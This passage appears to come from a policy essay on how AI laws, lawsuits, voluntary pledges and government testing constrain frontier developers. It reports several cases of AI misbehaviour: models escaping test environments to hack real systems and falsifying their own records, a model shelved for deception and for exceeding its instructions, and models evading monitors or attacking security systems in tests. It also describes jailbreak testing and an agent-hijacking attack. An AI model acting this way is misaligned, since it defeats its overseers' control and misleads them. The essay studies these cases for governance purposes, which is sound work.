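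This defence shows a weakness in making a company's own policy binding. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but it would first need evidence of what the company meant when it wrote the framework. An investigator would want the earlier drafts, the messages from the days before the release and the results of the tests for autonomy. Judging those results requires technical staff, and SB 53 does not provide them.

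The Attorney General's office does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint in the following ten months. It may have investigated and found no breach, or it may never have investigated, and other developers cannot tell which. A public ruling could have influenced them even without a large penalty, much as a fine on one American paper mill influenced other mills. If the office had cleared OpenAI and explained why, other companies would also have learned how clearly they must write their frameworks.

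OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by correcting the wording before the release. SB 53 may therefore lead developers to write more precise policies, which would make later breaches easier to prove, but it could also lead them to add exceptions.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most events in that category involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody died or was injured in the breach.

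An incident can also be reportable without an injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The case for excluding the incident is not clear-cut. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, but METR later found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. A lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to elicit this deception. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and its officials evidently did not think the incident qualified.

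Better enforcement would not have fixed this problem, because OpenAI had no duty to report the breach under the state's interpretation of the law. It disclosed the breach anyway. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53. The disclosures therefore cannot count as compliance with the law's reporting rule.

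State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of safety practices and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and he was also running for Congress. Still, an auditor who could inspect the test environment would have had a better chance of finding the fault than an office waiting for a report, although an annual audit might have come at the wrong time.

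*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. The company may have changed its mind after the breach. It may also prefer a rule that binds its competitors, since a developer that discloses its failures looks worse than one that stays silent. In November, Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs.

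### California's investigation and subpoena

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in early September 2026. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he had cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment concerned an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Such an agreement falls between a statute and a non-binding promise because it binds only the company that signed it.

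At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In its complaint, filed on 16 November, the state said OpenAI had responded with public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accused the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

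If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI provided less information under a binding demand than METR obtained by invitation. Part of the difference has innocent explanations. OpenAI had agreed on METR's questions beforehand, while anything it gives the state can become evidence against it, so a company facing a possible penalty has good reason to have its lawyers read every page first.

The lawsuit is partly a way to get information, because the state can still ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over more, which METR could not do. Bonta's office filed the suit about ten weeks after announcing the investigation, which is fast for such a complicated case, but court orders for evidence may take much longer.

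### Why California sued under older laws

The cover page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community, such as a factory poisoning a river. SB 53 does not appear on the cover page or in the complaint's opening paragraphs.

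The state could still rely on SB 53 without listing it on the cover, since the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff argue that a business practice is unlawful because it breaks another statute. The allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies could support such a claim if those policies were part of its published framework. But the state's main account of the case does not depend on SB 53, which makes sense because the older laws have no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and no exemption for evaluations.

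The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with strong monitoring. If a court agrees, a voluntary safety promise carries more legal risk than its form suggests. A developer may be free to drop a promise, but it risks liability if it falsely tells the public it is keeping one. This risk applies only to promises specific enough to be proved false.

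General laws have disadvantages too. They do not define a secure test environment, so a judge will have to decide what counts as one after hearing from experts on both sides. OpenAI can argue that no developer knew how to prevent the problem at the time. A broad ban on unfair practices also gives a company less guidance than a rule that specifies when it must stop a test.

The financial penalty may be modest. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 or so losses of control that the state alleges counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. A court might instead count each misleading statement or affected person separately and reach a much larger figure. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the state is seeking an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order could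 matter more to the company than the penalty, whatever its size.

OpenAI had announced changes well before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused them. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, tightening control over model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. The state could still have had some influence, since Bonta says his office was involved from the start. But the breach had also embarrassed OpenAI and shown that its systems were insecure, and a competent company would have made many of these changes without a regulator.

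### Other cases under general laws

Private groups are using the Unfair Competition Law more ambitiously. On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. It alleges that companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control.

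Private plaintiffs cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for groups worried mainly about a future disaster. If they can show this, they could obtain internal documents that no regulator has yet published.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face breach. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes Florida's claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. The Florida Attorney General relied on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases. Duball also cites reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

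These cases are evidence that a government can act against a developer without first passing an AI law. But in these cases the government acted after a product had reached the public or an accident had happened. A law written for frontier AI can require a developer to assess a danger and report it to officials beforehand, as SB 53 does in part.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet required developers to do anything. It will give them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline is useful only if developers have to report the incident, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

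Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing one particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against letting inspectors see a company's current tests, since inspectors could adapt their questions as the technology changes.

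Developers may change their reporting procedures before the RAISE Act takes effect, as they prepared documents for SB 53. Such changes would be hard to attribute to New York alone, because a large developer will probably write one procedure that satisfies all three states. The strictest state's law will then influence how the developer operates elsewhere.

### China's checks before release

China controls the release of public AI services more directly than Europe or the United States. Since 15 August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, review the company's documents and put test questions to the model. By the end of March 2025, companies had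 registered 346 generative AI services.

A technical standard from 2024 makes part of the review measurable. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering different dangers. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An official can check compliance by repeating the test, whereas compliance with a general duty to reduce systemic risk is much harder to check.

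China's rules have affected launches. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to get official approval before a release. Chinese companies also train and filter their models to give acceptable answers on political subjects, which they would have less reason to do without the reviews.

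China's regulator has a binding rule and the staff and local offices to apply it. An unregistered chatbot with millions of users is easy for the authorities to find, and they can order its removal. A company that needs the Chinese market therefore expects to lose more by skipping the review than by delaying its launch.

Many of the questions in these checks concern politics, discrimination and other harmful content rather than hacking, so a model that can hack into other companies can still pass. The 2023 rules also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. They would not cover an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, although Chinese officials could use other powers against the company.

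## What have voluntary pledges and testing made developers do so far?

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their tests. The British and American officials who test frontier models have no such power, so they depend on what developers agree to do. Developers have made public promises about safety, and some have agreed to let government staff test their models. The testing has led to documented fixes, but there is much less evidence that promises alone changed anything.

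### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limitations and protecting unreleased model weights. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

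Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public evidence whether companies had kept the eight promises. They used the promises' wording to write 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, one promise became four questions about whether a company empowered its safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company scored a point on a question if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

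The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. Many of those 11, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, but Meta is. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must have averaged only a little over half. These low scores are worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

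A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The scores could also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and a company could gain a point by describing a practice it followed badly.

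It is even harder to know whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, and early signatories generally did better than later ones, but these companies may already have been doing more. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

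The original promises also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another that the promises didn't cover. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

### A late safety report under the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and publish safety frameworks. They also promised to be open about this work, including the role of governments and other outsiders. Google, one of the 16, released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later.

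In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. It had earlier called the March version of its model experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

Google's defence that the model was experimental is weak, because people could already use the model and the label did not make it safer. Google has a stronger case on the wording of the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for a safety report. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, so Google and its critics could each keep believing they were right.

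### What government testers receive

AISI and CAISI (the American centre now called CAISSI) get much more than a public promise, although developers can withdraw their access.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **What developers provide** | Unreleased models, including versions trained not to refuse requests | Unreleased models, frequently with reduced or removed safeguards |
| **When** | Often before release | Before and after release |
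| **Who learns the results** | The developer and some government agencies; the public in some cases | The developer and other agencies; the public until the reported halt in June 2026 |
| **What the tester can require** | Nothing | Nothing |

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part.

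NIST describes one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". CAISI can therefore tell a developer about a dangerous flaw, but it cannot make the developer fix it, delay the release or tell the public. AISI is in the same position. Neither body can require developers to share their next model, which is how AISI lost access for 17 days in September.

The public also learns little about individual models. The business magazine Raconteur reported that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations and had released results for 22 models without naming them. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get around these models' safeguards. They succeeded at least once with every model and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts.

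Leaving developers' names out of AISI's results weakens the pressure on each developer. A bank choosing between two chatbots cannot avoid the less secure one without knowing which one it is, so that chatbot's developer loses no business. However, developers might share less with AISI if they expected a public ranking. AISI is effectively giving up some of this pressure in exchange for access, which makes sense only if developers fix the faults it privately reports to them.

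AISI does sometimes name companies. On 4 August 2026 it identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models behind the unsanctioned actions in its July tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), another testing organisation reported similar incidents the same day. The disclosures also embarrassed the testers, because the models had reached real systems from test environments the testers were responsible for. eWeek reports that AISI found no resulting harm, but a government that asks for models without safeguards needs the skill to contain them.

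### Repairs after outside tests

The best evidence that voluntary testing changes developers' behaviour comes from a few repairs made in 2025.

| What the testers found | What the developer did | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
| AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse | Changed the products, the enforcement of its policies and the training of its filters | OpenAI |
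| AISI and CAISI found ways around the filters on Anthropic's Claude models | Patched some weaknesses and redesigned part of the system | Anthropic |

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, flaws in ChatGPT Agent let an attacker, under certain conditions, control the user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI staff combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and their attack worked about half the time.

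For the tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI a version of the model that would not refuse requests, and let the testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors users' conversations. They could therefore adjust their next attack based on why the last one had failed, which someone using the public product would have had to guess.

The evidence in all three cases comes mainly from the developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, so it evidently did not think they misdescribed its work. But AISI also benefits from accounts that make its testing look useful. An independent check would involve repeating the original attacks on the repaired products and publishing how many still worked.

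These repairs probably count as a real constraint on the companies, because the testers found faults the companies had missed. They were also fairly easy to make. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, which it probably could not have done if the fix had meant giving up an important feature. Redesigning a safeguard takes more work, but the company can still keep selling the product.

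Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved more generally. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer one. Computer Weekly quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The increase is consistent with that description, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from AISI's advice, since developers also had their own testers and reasons to prevent misuse.

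### Have outside tests delayed a release?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly said that it cancelled or postponed a model because of what a government tester found. Two cases come close, but in both the developer gave other reasons.

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos from the public before AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its findings. The published findings therefore cannot explain the decision, although AISI might have shared some results privately beforehand. In June, Anthropic released a public version with additional safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's tests influenced those safeguards.

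OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August. OpenAI had found in its own evaluations that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore rated Astra "Critical" for hacking under its safety framework, the first model to get that rating, which meant Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

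OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that in a simulated test where the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to the breach and is the only source for the result.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies gave models to AISI and CAISI, so the testing agreements alone cannot explain why only one paused. OpenAI's accident is a more likely reason.

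### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second American arrangement for reviewing models before release. It gave the central role to security agencies instead of CAISI and works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
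2. They set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models are above it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developer of a covered model for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

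Developers do not have to take part, and the order gives the government no power to block a release. The order allows 30 days, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo. A check that takes eight weeks, like the longer one in the staffing example, would not fit into 30 days unless the testers had more people or started earlier.

The last step could also weaken the review. AISI's and CAISI's findings led to repairs because the testers told the company what was wrong. The NSA may have good reasons to keep a result secret, for example if it would reveal how American spies break into computers. But if the NSA doesn't tell the developer about a fault, the review can't help the developer fix it, and the developer may release the model without knowing the fault exists.

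The order's tests are also limited to hacking ability, so a model that deceives its users or helps someone make a biological weapon could stay below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo describes.

### The halt to publication

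The same Wall Street Journal report, published on 9 June, said that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. The report relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

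Secrecy can be justified when a report would show criminals how to misuse a model, and officials were reportedly worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But CAISI could have published its conclusions without the dangerous details, which would have kept some commercial pressure on developers.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the halt. He asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that publication helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI evaluations he cited covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. American developers could therefore gain from some CAISI reports and lose from others, which may help explain why OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen the centre.

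### A framework the public could not read

The executive order required a framework by 1 August explaining how the new reviews would work. The White House met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

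The reviews would not cover lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares small developers a burden and may be harmless if their models are far below the frontier. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so a mistake about its abilities would be harder to correct than one about Astra's.

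By early September, groups on the left and right were calling on the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping it secret helped large companies, because they had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. A new company could hardly prepare for a review without knowing the rules. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

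OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during this period. Its *Safety overview* for the launch describes the company's own tests and external attempts to get around the safeguards, but does not mention a federal review. The government may have reviewed the model anyway. Without a public framework, outsiders could not tell what OpenAI would have had to do to take part properly in a review.

### The September accord

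On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's tests in May but did not sign the commitment.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company would introduce "robust internal controls" and work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether they were effective. A committee of the company's board would then examine the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves. The text left open whether the steps could later become law.

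The accord had no deadlines at first. Trump named four officials to lead a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which would oversee it. The body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). When it began work in mid-October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it could not fine companies that did not report them.

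The government can pressure developers in other ways, though. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer might sign a voluntary accord partly to avoid a similar dispute. But such pressure is a poor way to enforce safety promises, because the government may punish a company over a political disagreement and leave a real breach unpunished.

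In early December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
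| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is complying |

By 6 December the accord had mainly produced this list of dates, none of which had arrived. The commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that misses that deadline can still argue that it kept its word.

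The timetable is still an improvement on the promises of 2023. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them and publicly verifiable. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to judge whether the audit is any good. Each company hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform, and will set its own internal standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if they are too low.

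Under the accord, the auditors' reports also go to a committee of the company's board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so they have more power over a developer than AISI does. But they answer to shareholders who may want a quick release. The arrangement would be stronger if the auditors also had to send serious findings to a government body.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

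OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer giving up a release under its own standards. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up an important product it had already spent money on, and gave rivals more time to catch up.

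OpenAI sacrificed less than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other GPT-6 models only the previous week, so its customers already had new products. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Safety and commercial interest also aligned at least partly, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially if customers are supposed to let it work alone.

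OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. A company has less reason to invent a bad result than a good one, so its account is fairly believable. But the public first learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. If the model had narrowly passed, or if managers had overruled the safety team, outsiders might never have known.

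OpenAI was under unusual outside pressure when it shelved the model. After the Hugging Face breach, another accident would have damaged its reputation much more, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. California's Attorney General had opened an investigation that month, and the AI Office had begun sending formal questions to leading developers in August. SB 53 also required OpenAI to follow the safety framework it had written and published, so violating the framework could bring a legal penalty. It is unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve the model.

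Any of these pressures, or the judgement of its own safety staff, might have led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The case shows that a developer can hold back a model without a regulator's order, but not that it would do so if no regulator, court or investor were watching. The federal review created in June might have missed the model's reported faults, deception and disregard for instructions, because its tests measure hacking ability.

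OpenAI had considerable discretion over the release of GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model because it judged Astra better behaved overall and had added other safeguards. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided which weaknesses were acceptable in September.

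## What can a law do that a well-staffed voluntary body cannot?

OpenAI made the final decision on Astra alone, but a statute can give an official the power to overrule a developer. Supporters of legislation also argue that it can give outsiders access to an unwilling company, cover developers that would never volunteer, protect employees who raise concerns, and stay in force after the people who made a promise have left. All of these advantages are real, but most are smaller in practice than in theory.

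### Access to an unwilling company

When American developers withheld their models in September, AISI could only wait, whereas the AI Office can now fine a developer that refuses access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would make access more routine. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time.

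But a company that is legally compelled to share information may still hand over very little, as California says OpenAI did in response to its subpoena. An overseer also has to know that a document exists before demanding it, which is easier when engineers talk freely. Still, this cooperation lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A legal right of access is most useful as a minimum, and an overseer that has one can still seek voluntary cooperation first.

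### Companies that refuse to join

A statute can cover capable developers that would not join a voluntary scheme, but only if they fit its definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, all developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, as Policy Gradients notes in a favourable review. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework would apply only to companies that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A start-up that had spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would be exempt from that duty, although its model might be as dangerous as that of a company the duty covers.

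The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

Foreign models with downloadable weights are even harder to govern. The Next Web reported in July that developers had ranked Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, above the leading American models on a coding leaderboard. A government can ban a company from selling a model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A voluntary body has an advantage here because its staff can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission.

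### Stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay for a while. The bill would also make wilful disobedience a crime, which would probably worry executives more.

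The Secretary could rarely use this power, because the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as SB 53's. An order to stop OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach would have been hard to justify unless someone had foreseen a much worse accident.

A government might also stop a model by mistake or for political reasons. The Trump administration has already punished Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its technology. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that contested decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to judge their own products. The FRONTIER Act reduces the danger by requiring written reasons for an order and letting the developer demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify it.

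An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. Days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle or turn off any model that cost at least $100 million to train.

### Employees who speak up

A voluntary body can promise a whistleblower anonymity, but it can't stop a company from firing them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest AI safety measures to legislate, because Congress can copy older statutes such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud. SB 53 already protects some employees of AI developers.

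Laws that protect whistleblowers are weak when they don't define what employees may report. Khan was analysing OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks" but does not define the term. An employee would have to guess whether a court would later agree that a risk was severe, and could lose their career by guessing wrong.

It also matters whom employees may tell. OpenAI's blueprint covers reports to company leaders, regulators and "other appropriate authorities", which may not include a private evaluator such as METR. OpenAI reportedly accused the three safety researchers who left in the autumn of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. A legislature that wants outside evaluators to learn from a company's staff should name those evaluators in the law.

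### Changes of government and company policy

Only Congress could repeal a statute that required CAISI to publish, but without one, officials could halt the centre's publications with an instruction. Companies can change their policies just as quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several safety measures, including pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

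However, a legislature can weaken a law without repealing it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to 2027 and 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. A budget cut can also weaken a law, and it attracts less attention. Durability is also a disadvantage when a rule turns out to be wrong, because the obstacles to repealing a law also make it harder to correct.

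### When verification is enough, and when it is not

A simple game shows when developers need a sanction and when they only need to trust each other. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release models with the same fault. Each can release at once or delay for a month to fix it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B delays | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
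| **A releases at once** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B delays, A does better by delaying too (4 instead of 3), because it avoids an accident without losing customers. If B releases at once, A does better by releasing (2 instead of 0). Each developer therefore wants to take the precaution only if the other does.

If A thinks B will delay with probability q, delaying is worth 4q to A on average and releasing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Delaying is better only if q is more than two-thirds, so A may release at once even if it thinks B will probably delay.

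A promise from B to delay doesn't help much. B would make that promise even if it planned to release at once, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if A delays.

Verification solves this problem. A delays first, and an outside tester confirms it. B now compares 4 with 3 and delays as well. A can predict this, so it can safely go first. Nobody needs to threaten a penalty, and a voluntary body such as AISI could do the job if both companies gave it access and let it tell each what the other had done.

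Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to launch wins long contracts. If the tester confirms that A has delayed, B gets 4 by delaying and 5 by releasing, so it releases. If A releases, B gets 0 by delaying and 2 by releasing, so it still releases. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Even with accurate reports from the tester, both therefore release and get 2, when each would have got 4 if both had delayed.

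A sanction can change the result. If a developer that skips the precaution expects to lose more than 1, releasing alone is worth less than 4, and verification is enough again. If it expects to lose more than 2, it delays even when its rival does not. These are expected losses, so the sanction itself must be larger when overseers miss some breaches.

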